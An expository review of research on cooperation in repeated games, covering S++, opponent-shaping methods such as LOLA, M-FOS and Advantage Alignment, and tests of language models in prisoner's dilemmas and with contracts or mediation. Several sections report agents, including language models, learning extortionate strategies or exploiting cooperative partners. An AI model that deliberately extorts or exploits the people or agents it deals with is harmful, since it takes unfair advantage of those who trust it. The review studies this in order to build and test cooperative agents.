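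Many algorithms for choosing between experts minimise regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned by using its best expert if its partner's moves had stayed the same. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, shows how this misleads an agent whose partner plays tit-for-tat. Over 20 rounds with payoffs of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, always cooperating earns 0.6 a round and always defecting earns 0.24. Yet the cooperator has a regret of 0.4 a round and the defector has none, because regret does not account for how tit-for-tat would have responded to different moves. Crandall's alternative measure, disappointment, does account for this, and is 0.36 a round for the defector and zero for the cooperator. An agent cannot calculate disappointment during play without knowing its partner's strategy, so it is useful mainly for evaluation.

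The S++ algorithm instead compares experts with an aspiration level, its current estimate of an achievable payoff. It chooses only among experts that could earn at least that much, follows one for a period of several rounds, then moves the aspiration level towards the payoff it received. If the level starts at 3 and moves a tenth of the way each time, seven periods at 1 point a round bring it just below 2. The agent can then accept a compromise worth 2 points, which it would have rejected at the start.

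*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared S++ with 24 other algorithms in two-player, two-choice games lasting 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. S++ ranked first or second on all six measures at every game length. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the full range of games.

S++ had more difficulty cooperating with people. In an initial study of four games, S++ and a human cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, and pairs of people also struggled to cooperate. An earlier experiment, *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014), found that S++ pairs earned more than human pairs, although the S++ pairs did poorly in the early rounds of one game.

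Crandall and colleagues then added messages, such as proposals and threats, that reflected the expert S++ was following. In a study with 66 participants, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, whether people played each other or the algorithm. The algorithm usually kept its promises and continued to cooperate once both players were cooperating. Many people did neither, and those who abandoned cooperation almost always earned less as a result.

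### Methods since 2024

Newer methods build reciprocity into the reward instead of switching between finished policies. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) describes an agent that keeps a running balance of how much its partner has helped or harmed it. The agent receives an extra reward equal to this balance times the effect of its move on the partner's expected return. With a balance of −2, a move that lowers the partner's expected return by 1 point adds 2 points to the agent's reward, and a move that raises it by 1 point subtracts 2. Further training should preserve this behaviour as long as the designer keeps the extra reward.

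Punishment can also harm the punisher, as it did when learning tit-for-tat faced an ordinary selfish learner. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) base the strength of punishment on both the severity of the defection, which a separate learned module estimates, and a punishment probability that changes over time. Their method outperformed existing ones in several multi-step games.

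*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) presents a method that, unlike approximate Markov tit-for-tat, doesn't require training on both players' rewards. It covers only two-player games, where the agent always knows who defected and can punish only that player. In larger groups, a selfish policy would punish cooperators along with the defector.

An agent with human partners may also face the machine penalty, people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with each other. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that language-model agents overcame it when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically.

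## Training agents to influence how their partners learn

An independent learner treats its partner as fixed, so it cannot account for the fact that reciprocating now would make the partner more cooperative later. Opponent shaping trains an agent to consider how its moves change what its partner learns. It is the main way for a designer to get cooperation without supplying a fallback strategy. Agents trained this way can learn something like tit-for-tat on their own, but some learn to exploit their partners instead.

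### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method known as LOLA. Let V¹ and V² be the long-run payoffs of the agent and its partner, and let θ¹ and θ² be the adjustable numbers that define their strategies. An independent learner changes θ¹ to raise V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA agent changes θ¹ to raise

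V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η × (the gradient of V² with respect to θ²).

Δθ² is the next step the partner would take if it were an independent learner with learning rate η. This step depends on θ¹ because the partner learns from how the agent plays, so the agent can choose θ¹ partly to influence the step.

A donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 shows why this leads to tit-for-tat. Suppose the partner cooperates at random in half of all rounds, while the agent cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperates and q after the partner defects. As in the section on gradient-following agents, each extra cooperative move earns the partner 2(p − q) − 1 points. Raising p therefore makes the partner learn to cooperate more, and raising q makes it learn to cooperate less. The table shows how strongly each consideration favors raising or lowering p and q when p = q and η = 1/4.

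| | Push on p | Push on q |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the agent's current payoff | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Effect through the partner's next learning step | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +0.5 | −1.5 |

An independent learner follows only the first row, so it lowers both p and q until it always defects. A LOLA agent follows the total, so it raises p and lowers q, moving towards tit-for-tat. Once p − q exceeds 1/2, the partner also gains by cooperating.

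Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on this game with 2 points subtracted from every payoff, so that mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 a round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the researchers had not expected the agents to rediscover that strategy.

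LOLA also improved results against a partner that did not use it. A LOLA agent earned −1.28 against an independent learner, while a second independent learner in its place earned −1.99. The LOLA agent's partner earned −1.54, so both players gained, though unequally.

LOLA needs the partner's parameters, or a model fitted to the partner's moves, which works less well. In Coins, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour when they had each other's parameters, and about 60 per cent when they had to fit a model. LOLA also assumes that the partner is an independent learner, which is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. Piche and colleagues point out that the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters,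 which rules it out for language models.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a method for partners that update beliefs instead of following a gradient. The method calculates how the agent's moves will change its partner's beliefs over several rounds of updating. Depending on its rewards, the agent may learn to make those beliefs more favourable to cooperation or to confuse its partner.

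### Extortion

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, whereas model-free shaping covers the partner's whole course of learning and needs no formula for how the partner learns. The partner updates its strategy after each game, while the shaping agent updates only after a series of games and tries to maximise its total score over the series. The shaping agent can therefore give up points early to teach its partner a habit that earns the agent more points later.

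Agents trained with one such method, M-FOS, rediscovered the extortionate strategies mentioned earlier. These strategies guarantee that a player's gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple, greater than one, of its partner's gain.

In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, a small change turns tit-for-tat into extortion. Suppose a player always defects after its partner defects, but cooperates only 80 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates. If the partner cooperates in a share x of rounds, the player cooperates in 0.8x. On average, the player then earns 2x − 0.8x = 1.2x a round and the partner earns 1.6x − x = 0.6x, so the player earns twice as much whatever the value of x.

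The partner's best response is still to cooperate every time, because that earns it 0.6 points a round instead of 0. Lowering p reduces what the partner earns by cooperating. At p = 0.6, full cooperation earns the partner 0.2 and the extortionist 1.4. Below p = 0.5, the partner loses points by cooperating, so the extortion fails.

### Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment, which Juan Agustin Duque and colleagues published in 2025, makes shaping computationally practical for large models. It assumes that the partner tends to choose moves with higher estimated value, so an agent can influence the partner's behaviour by changing what the partner's moves are worth.

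In ordinary policy-gradient training, a move becomes more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the agent could expect at that point. Let A¹ₜ be the agent's advantage in round t and A²ₜ the partner's. Advantage Alignment replaces A¹ₜ with

A¹ₜ + βγ × (sum over earlier rounds k of γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ) × A²ₜ.

- A¹ₜ is the ordinary term, which favours moves that benefit the agent.
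- The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done so far. The discount factor γ gives recent rounds more weight. The partner's moves affect these results, so the sum tends to be negative if the partner has lately been defecting.
- A²ₜ measures how much the current round benefits or costs the partner.
- β sets the strength of the added term. At β = 0, the agent is an independent learner.

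In the same donation game, if both players are equally likely to cooperate or defect and later rounds are ignored, cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for the partner. Defecting has an advantage of +0.5 for the agent and −1 for the partner. If the partner defected in the last round, leaving the agent 1 point worse off than expected, and earlier rounds went as expected, the sum is −0.9 with γ = 0.9. With β = 1, the added term is then −0.81 times the partner's advantage. If the partner had cooperated instead, the added term would be +0.81 times the partner's advantage.

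| Partner's last move | Total for cooperating now | Total for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31 | 0.5 + 0.81 = +1.31 |
| Cooperated | −0.5 + 0.81 = +0.31 | 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31 |

Training makes moves with positive totals more likely, so the agent learns to answer defection with a move that harms its partner and to answer cooperation with a move that helps it.

The second row depends on β. If β were below about 0.62, cooperating would have a negative total even after the partner had cooperated, and the agent would learn to defect. If β is very large, the added term can reward an agent for doing badly as long as its partner does badly too, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Piche and colleagues saw this happen and chose the smallest β that reliably kept agents from becoming greedy.

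*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups that adds up the advantages of all the agent's partners. It uses the same sum over earlier rounds for every partner, so an agent that has suffered from one partner's defection may learn to make moves that harm the others as well.

### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in the three games where ordinary training had made language models greedy. They ran the training eight times in each game. The model played about half its games against earlier versions of itself.

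In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators. They lost only the first round against partners that always defected. The table gives average points per round in the two games about dividing items.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Trained agent against a greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
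| Unconditional cooperator against a greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The trained agents lost little to greedy ones, and a greedy agent earned less from them than a copy of the trained agent did. They were less fair to partners that never retaliated. In Split No-Comm, they averaged 134 points against an unconditional cooperator, which averaged about 103.

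A harder test is whether a new agent can learn to exploit the trained one. In Trust-and-Split, a new agent that trained against a frozen copy of the trained agent learned to cooperate, whereas one that trained against GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it. In a single run, an agent also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano.

Giving an untrained model a written instruction to play tit-for-tat did not fully replace this training. The model followed the instruction in the prisoner's dilemma but failed to establish robust cooperation in the other two games.

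In each of the two games about dividing items, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. The failed runs also began to produce badly formatted answers. The averages in the table include these failures, so the six successful runs of Trust-and-Split must have averaged about 46 out of a possible 50 points. With the same settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down after about 400 steps.

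Agents became greedy in Split No-Comm when they did not train against earlier versions of themselves. This training was not enough by itself, because agents became greedy in every game when β was zero. Advantage Alignment requires the partner's rewards during training, although the finished agent can play without them. These rewards are easy to get in self-play, but two competing companies may not want to share them.

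### A language model that learns to exploit

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted model-free shaping to language models, using two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model. One copy was an independent learner that updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games. The shaper saw the last round's moves and a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

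In the prisoner's dilemma, two independent learners ended up earning 1.00 point a round each, the payoff for mutual defection. A shaper earned 3.96 points a round, and its partner earned 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then less while its partner continued to cooperate. It succeeded whether its partner initially cooperated about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. Giving one independent learner a similar count of past outcomes did not produce the same effect.

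This goes beyond extortion, in which the partner at least gains by cooperating. Here the partner would have earned about ten times as much by always defecting. It probably failed to learn this because it had almost stopped defecting, so its training data no longer showed what defection would earn.

The same method helped both players when their interests were closer. In the stag hunt, two independent learners averaged 1.30 points each, while a shaper and its partner averaged 3.96 each. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it earned the most from mutual cooperation, all runs led to mutual cooperation. Rewarding the shaper for both players' total payoff would not have worked as well, because in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperates while its partner defects.

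These experiments paired a shaper with an independent learner, so they do not show what happens when two language models try to shape each other.

### Cooperation from not knowing the partner

Earlier methods either calculate the partner's influence explicitly or give the two players different learning schedules. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) did neither and instead changed the training partners.

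The agents were sequence models, networks that base each move on everything that has happened in the game so far. They played the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 for 100 rounds. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

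The researchers tried two training methods. Advantage actor–critic (A2C) is a standard method that follows gradients to increase each agent's own payoff. Predictive policy improvement is a practical approximation of the embedded Bayesian agents described earlier. Each agent has a network that learns to predict whole games, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds for each option and shifts its choice towards the one with the better result. It then retrains the network on the games it has played.

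Both methods led the learners to cooperate with each other across ten runs. The researchers then removed one part of the arrangement at a time.

| Training partners | Partner's identity | How learners ended up playing each other |
|---|---|---|
| Learners and random fixed strategies | Hidden | Cooperation |
| Learners and random fixed strategies | Revealed | Defection |
| Learners only | No fixed strategies to distinguish | Defection |

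In the second condition, agents received either the fixed partner's exact probabilities or a signal that the partner was a learner. The third condition is harder to interpret for the predictive agents, because the researchers also replaced their initial training data with games of purely random moves. But the A2C agents, which had no such initial training, also ended up defecting.

The earlier finding that random partners favour defection applies to an agent that must play every partner in the same way. The first condition still succeeds because some partners reward cooperation, and in a 100-round game an agent has time to find out which kind it faces and respond accordingly.

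### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation by training predictive agents in three separate stages.

1. **Adapting within a game.** They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy from the opening rounds and switch to the best response, without any change to its network during the game.
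2. **Becoming open to extortion.** They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen agent moved towards whatever paid best, the new agent could reward it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share.
3. **Extorting each other.** They then trained two of these extortionists together. Each agent's pressure made the other cooperate more, first within a game and then, as training reinforced the change, from one game to the next.

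The 80 per cent extortionist from earlier helps to explain the last stage. Two such players with fixed strategies end up defecting, since each returns less cooperation than it receives. But each has a degree of reciprocity of 0.8, above the threshold of 0.5, so each can gain by cooperating more. The gradient formula for q gives (2 × 0.8 − 1)/(1 − 0.8²), or about 1.67, so a player that starts to forgive 1 per cent of defections raises its own payoff by about 0.017 points a round. Both players have the same reason to forgive, and mutual cooperation grows as they do.

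Training with a mixed pool combines the three stages. The pool's fixed strategies force agents to keep adapting within each game, which lets other learners influence them. Partway through training, learners tried to extort each other in the opening rounds and then cooperated more as the game went on.

This also explains the other two conditions. An agent that knows its partner is a learner does not need to infer anything from the partner's moves, so it can settle on defecting against all learners. The partner then cannot influence it and has no reason to cooperate. An agent that trains only with other learners has little reason to learn to infer and adapt.

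The agents therefore learned to cooperate because they didn't know their partner and had to infer who it was and adapt. By contrast, when Duffy and colleagues told people that a robot followed grim trigger, the information helped them see when cooperation would benefit them. The robot already had a strategy that rewarded cooperation, whereas the learners in Weis and colleagues' experiment had yet to develop one. Labeling partners during training may remove the need to infer and adapt that would lead agents to reciprocate.

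The evidence for this chain is stronger for the predictive agents than for the A2C agents. In the second stage, the new A2C agent earned about 1.25 points a round, more than mutual cooperation yields, but its irregular play looked more like a complicated trick than steady extortion. In the third stage, A2C pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some then returned to defection.

### How far these results go

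Weis and colleagues studied one game with two players, two moves and small networks. They suggest that language models could follow the same path because they already adapt to what they read and train on varied material, but did not test this. Piche and colleagues give some reason for caution, since their language models played half of their training games against earlier versions of themselves and still became greedy without the Advantage Alignment term. However, earlier versions of a single model are far less varied than random strategies, and those games lasted only ten rounds.

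The choice of random strategies may also matter. Drawing every probability uniformly guarantees some partners that reward cooperation and some that punish it. A pool of existing commercial agents might contain mostly partners that always cooperate, and agents trained against them would learn to exploit them.

Independent attempts to reproduce this line of work have had mixed results. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, matched LOLA's original scores almost exactly. But none of their six runs reproduced the cooperation that Advantage Alignment had produced in small networks playing the prisoner's dilemma. They also failed to reproduce the mixed-pool training results of COALA-PG, an earlier method from some of Weis's co-authors. The code for these two experiments had not been released, so differences in the rebuilt versions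 could explain the failures. Lee and colleagues did not test Weis and colleagues' own method.

The same paper shows how easily shaping can produce agents that exploit some partners and cooperate with others. Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, learns a rule for changing a strategy after each 20-round match. They trained the rule mainly against copies and independent learners to maximise the agent's payoff over many matches. The table gives the points per round that the agent in each row earned over 50 matches of the standard prisoner's dilemma.

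| Agent | Against an independent learner | Against M-FOS | Against SHAPER | Against LOLA | Against DUOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 3.88 | – | 1.42 | 1.66 | 2.00 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.35 | – | 1.92 | 2.13 |
| LOLA | 2.90 | 1.53 | 1.77 | – | 2.76 |
| DUOS | 3.96 | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.58 | 2.93 |

SHAPER is a later version of model-free shaping that uses a single recurrent network. All four methods did well against an independent learner, but most pairs of different methods scored much less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation. M-FOS and SHAPER, which had trained only against independent learners, scored about 1.4 points each when paired. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, mutual extortion led to cooperation between agents that continued to train together, but this result is not guaranteed for agents that learned extortion separately.

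DUOS agents cooperated in over 99 per cent of the final rounds with copies, including copies from different training runs. Against an independent learner, they ended up cooperating in 16 per cent of rounds while their partner cooperated in 93 per cent. A designer who tested a DUOS agent only against copies would therefore miss how often it defects against independent learners.

Examining the agent's final strategy would not show how it achieved this either, because the exploitation depended on the order in which the agent changed its behaviour. When Lee and colleagues had the agent play its final strategy unchanged from the first match, the independent learner cooperated in only 14 per cent of rounds.

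In Coins, DUOS learned a rule almost identical to ordinary policy gradient and did not shape its partner. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the limited kind of rule they let it learn in that game. Success in a two-move game is therefore weak evidence that a shaping method will work in a more complex one.

### Choosing a shaping method

Which methods are usable depends on what information is available about the partner. Refinements of LOLA such as *COLA* and *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) have most of the same requirements as LOLA. For language models whose designer controls both sides of the training, Advantage Alignment has the best evidence so far. If the partner's rewards are unavailable, training against a varied pool of partners whose identities are hidden is worth trying first in a small version of the game.

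| Method | Information about the partner | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Its payoffs and learning rule, plus its parameters or a model fitted to its moves | The partner may not learn as assumed |
| Model-free shaping | Its behaviour over many updates; M-FOS also uses its strategy in simple games | The agent learns to exploit independent learners |
| Advantage Alignment | Its rewards, during training only | Some runs still end in greedy play |
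| Varied pool with hidden identities | Only its moves | The pool may reward exploitation, and the method is untested in larger games |

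## Testing agents against unfamiliar partners

An agent that cooperates perfectly with copies of itself may still be easy to exploit. The table shows four strategies under the standard payoffs at δ = 0.9. It gives the agent's total with a copy, then both players' totals when the partner plays whatever response earns it the most.

| Agent's strategy | Agent with a copy | Agent against the best response | Partner playing the best response |
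|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 30 | 4.7 | 31.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Self-play cannot distinguish these strategies, because copies that always cooperate never have to respond to a defection. Copies also share habits that a stranger lacks. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a cooking game in which agents trained through self-play did moderately well with a skilled partner but very badly with an unhelpful one. They had learned to do one part of the work and rely on the partner for the rest.

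### A sequence of tests

The tester turns off learning, hides the partner's identity from the agent, and records both players' moves and payoffs. The first five partners below follow fixed rules and take little compute to run. The last two have to be trained. Totals are for the standard payoffs at δ = 0.9.

| Partner | Good result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | The agent stops cooperating after one round and earns 9 of a possible 10 | It keeps returning to cooperation, or never stops and earns 0 |
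| Always-cooperate | Both earn 30 | The agent exploits its partner, earning up to 50 and leaving it with 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Both earn 30 | An early defection starts a cycle of retaliation, and the two earn about 26 and 24 |
| Tit-for-tat with accidental defections | Cooperation recovers after each accident | Cooperation gradually disappears |
| Defects until punished | The agent punishes, then offers to cooperate, and earns about 23 | It never punishes and earns 0, or never offers to cooperate again and earns 9 |
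| New agent trained to exploit the frozen one | The new agent learns to cooperate | The new agent earns more than 30 and the tested agent far less |
| Independently trained agents | Scores are close to those with copies | The agent cooperates with copies but fights with others |

A high score against a partner that always cooperates can mean that the agent is exploiting it. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the agent is for, so the designer should decide this before seeing the results.

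The test with errors needs long games. Suppose a tit-for-tat partner defects by accident in 10 per cent of the rounds in which it means to cooperate. If the agent also plays tit-for-tat, the partner's chance of cooperating falls to 59 per cent by round 10 and 7 per cent by round 50. Eventually both defect forever, because no accident turns a defection back into cooperation. An agent that instead cooperates after a fifth of the partner's defections averages about 2.4 points a round in the long run.

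Strict tit-for-tat also fails against a partner that defects until punished and then copies the agent's last move. The agent loses the first round and defects in the second. From then on, each copies the other's defection. To escape, the agent must cooperate in two consecutive rounds, the first of which earns it nothing. Generous tit-for-tat does this eventually because it randomly forgives some defections.

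In the exploitation test, the designer freezes the agent and trains a new one to maximise its own score against it, as Piche and colleagues did. If the new agent fails to exploit the frozen one, it may only have learned badly. The designer should therefore repeat the training with several settings and check that the same method can learn to exploit an agent that always cooperates. If the tested agent's moves depend only on the previous round, no training is necessary, because one of the 32 deterministic strategies of that kind is a best response and the designer can try them all.

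The independently trained agents should differ in training method as well as random starting values. If the tested agent does well with copies of itself but badly with these partners, the record of moves can help researchers tell whether it is exploiting them, misreading them or applying a different standard of fairness.

### Worked example: Melting Pot

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) provides more than 50 game environments and over 250 test scenarios. Designers can train agents in an environment for as long as they like, but the agents do not meet the test partners until the evaluation.

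In the repeated prisoner's dilemma environment, two players walk around a map collecting green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player zaps the other with a beam, both receive rewards based on what they hold, using the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and their inventories reset. Each player starts with one resource of each colour, so a player that picks up three green resources holds four green and one red, and counts as cooperating with probability 0.8. Trained agents usually interact more than 50 times in an episode.

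| Scenario | Partner | Good play for an agent that does not know its partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either mostly cooperates or mostly defects | Cooperate first, then defect if the partner does |
| 1 | Mostly cooperates | Cooperate, although defecting would score more |
| 2 | Mostly defects | Recognise this quickly and defect |
| 3 | Grim trigger | Cooperate throughout |
| 4 | Defects forever after a second defection | Cooperate throughout |
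| 5 | Tit-for-tat | Cooperate, and forgive to end any cycle of retaliation |
| 6 | Tit-for-tat with occasional defections | Forgive more readily |
| 7 | Cooperates for a while, then defects | Stop cooperating after the switch |
| 8 | Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat | Punish, then cooperate |
| 9 | As in 8, with occasional defections | Punish, then cooperate and forgive |

Probing a partner by defecting once is risky. It would be profitable in scenario 4 but would end cooperation in scenario 3.

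The main score is the tested agents' average return, so an agent that exploits the cooperator in scenario 1 scores higher than one that cooperates. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the partners' return, which would reveal the exploitation. The ten scenarios include neither a partner trained to exploit the tested agent nor partners trained independently to pursue their own payoffs, so a designer has to add both.

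Scores also depend on how well an agent moves around the map. Cross and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4 that wrote down hypotheses about its partner and kept those that predicted the partner's behaviour. It forgave the tit-for-tat partners and punished the partners in scenarios 8 and 9 until they began to cooperate. But a reinforcement-learning method called OPRE scored higher overall, perhaps because it collected resources more efficiently. Recording what both players hold at each interaction makes it possible to separate an agent's strategy from its skill at collecting.

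### How current language models play

A language model can be tested in the same way before anyone trains it for the game. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments with the standard payoffs, in which models played against ten classic strategies, each other, or both. Successful players became more common after each of five phases. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated as the chance of another round fell.

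| δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | GPT-4o mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85 | 88 |
| 0.75 | 77 | 87 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 96 |

In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament at δ = 0.25, where no equilibrium supports cooperation, Gemini adapted and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out. The two models had looked much alike at δ = 0.9, so a designer should test agents at more than one value of δ. Each tournament was run only once, and both models are now old.

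*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) made a larger comparison, testing 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed greatly between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 per cent.

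Affonso also reports how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated and how often it did so after its partner defected. The difference between these two rates is an estimate of r, the degree of reciprocity.

| Model | After cooperation (%) | After defection (%) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
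| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | −0.08 |

The first three models are above the reciprocity threshold for the standard payoffs, which is at most 2/3 without discounting. The last two give their partners no reason to cooperate. These estimates pool several games and come from ordinary play, in which the partner's last move often depends on the model's earlier moves. A test in which the partner moves at random would be more reliable.

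Models with similar reciprocity can still behave differently in the last round of a game of known length. In the last of ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round but never in the tenth. A designer who expects such games should therefore look at the last round separately.

The comparison is weaker for the largest models. Nine of these played only fixed strategies, once per combination, while the other 16 models also played each other, so some differences between large and small models may reflect their partners. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have since released newer ones. Earlier updates sometimes increased cooperation and sometimes reduced it, so a designer should repeat the tests after every change of model.

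### A reciprocating model with doubtful human partners

An agent that passes the tests may still face partners who do not cooperate. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment, begun in March 2026, in which 234 people played seven repeated games, mostly with GPT-5.2 as the partner. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and δ was 0.8, so p* was about 0.27.

When people could not communicate with the model, it opened with cooperation in at least 98 per cent of games, and an estimated 90 per cent of its play was tit-for-tat. Cooperating with it was worthwhile, yet an estimated 40 per cent of human play was always-defect, and people cooperated in only 49 per cent of rounds. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first.

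Some people learned to trust the model. Both players cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds in the first three games and 52 per cent in the last three. It is unclear whether people would have trusted another person more, because no human pairs played without communication.

A chat before the first round raised people's cooperation to 84 per cent and almost eliminated the always-defect strategy. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation was enough because the model behaved predictably afterwards. People kept their promises to cooperate in at least 94 per cent of cases but carried out threats to punish only half the time, so an agent should give more weight to a promise than to a threat.

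### Comparing ways to change the rules

Communication does not change the payoffs, but other mechanisms change what a player can gain by defecting or who can respond to a defection. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared several of these mechanisms using the same models and games.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and tested every combination of models three times. The models played four games:

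- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- a three-player public goods game, in which contributions benefit everyone equally
- a traveller's dilemma, in which two players choose a number from 2 to 5 and the lower choice wins a bonus at the other's expense
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns

Without a mechanism, the models played each game once. With repetition, they played the same partners again with δ = 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, they met new partners every round and saw those partners' recent records. A fuller version of the reputation condition also showed the records of the partners' past partners.

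Mediation lets players delegate their move to a third party whose plan everyone knows. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If its partner delegates, an agent earns 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If its partner doesn't, it earns the same either way. So an agent never earns less by delegating than by defecting, however little it trusts its partner.

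A contract changes the payoffs directly. If a player who defects must give their partner 2 points, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does. For both mechanisms, each model proposed a design, and the models then voted on which to use. They could still refuse to delegate or to accept the contract.

The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the result after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that scored well became more common.

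| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
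| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, mediation and contracts did only slightly better than repetition. Contracts helped most in the public goods game, where a player that punishes one free-rider by withholding its contribution also hurts the third player.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can each support cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium, although repetition and reputation require a high enough δ. Defection by everyone is also an equilibrium under each of them, so the differences in the table reflect how easily the models reach the cooperative outcome.

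### Why cooperation fell when partners varied

When partners change every round, the victim of a defection usually cannot retaliate, so another player who has read the defector's record must do it. Suppose B defects on A, and C later punishes B by defecting. If D then meets C and sees only that C defected, D may punish C for having punished B. In this way, a few defectors can spoil many players' records.

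The models cooperated even less when they had the fuller records, although these should help D recognise that C's defection was justified. They also tended to cooperate more when the records were shorter or δ was lower, even though a lower δ should weaken the reason to cooperate. This suggests that the models had trouble using the records. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, so building a good reputation brought little reward.

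The models' written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58 per cent of cases under reputation, more than under any other mechanism. One likely reason is that a record shows how a partner treated others but not why, and the agent has no time to learn how that partner responds to its own moves. GPT-5.2 classified the reasoning, which may not reveal what caused each decision.

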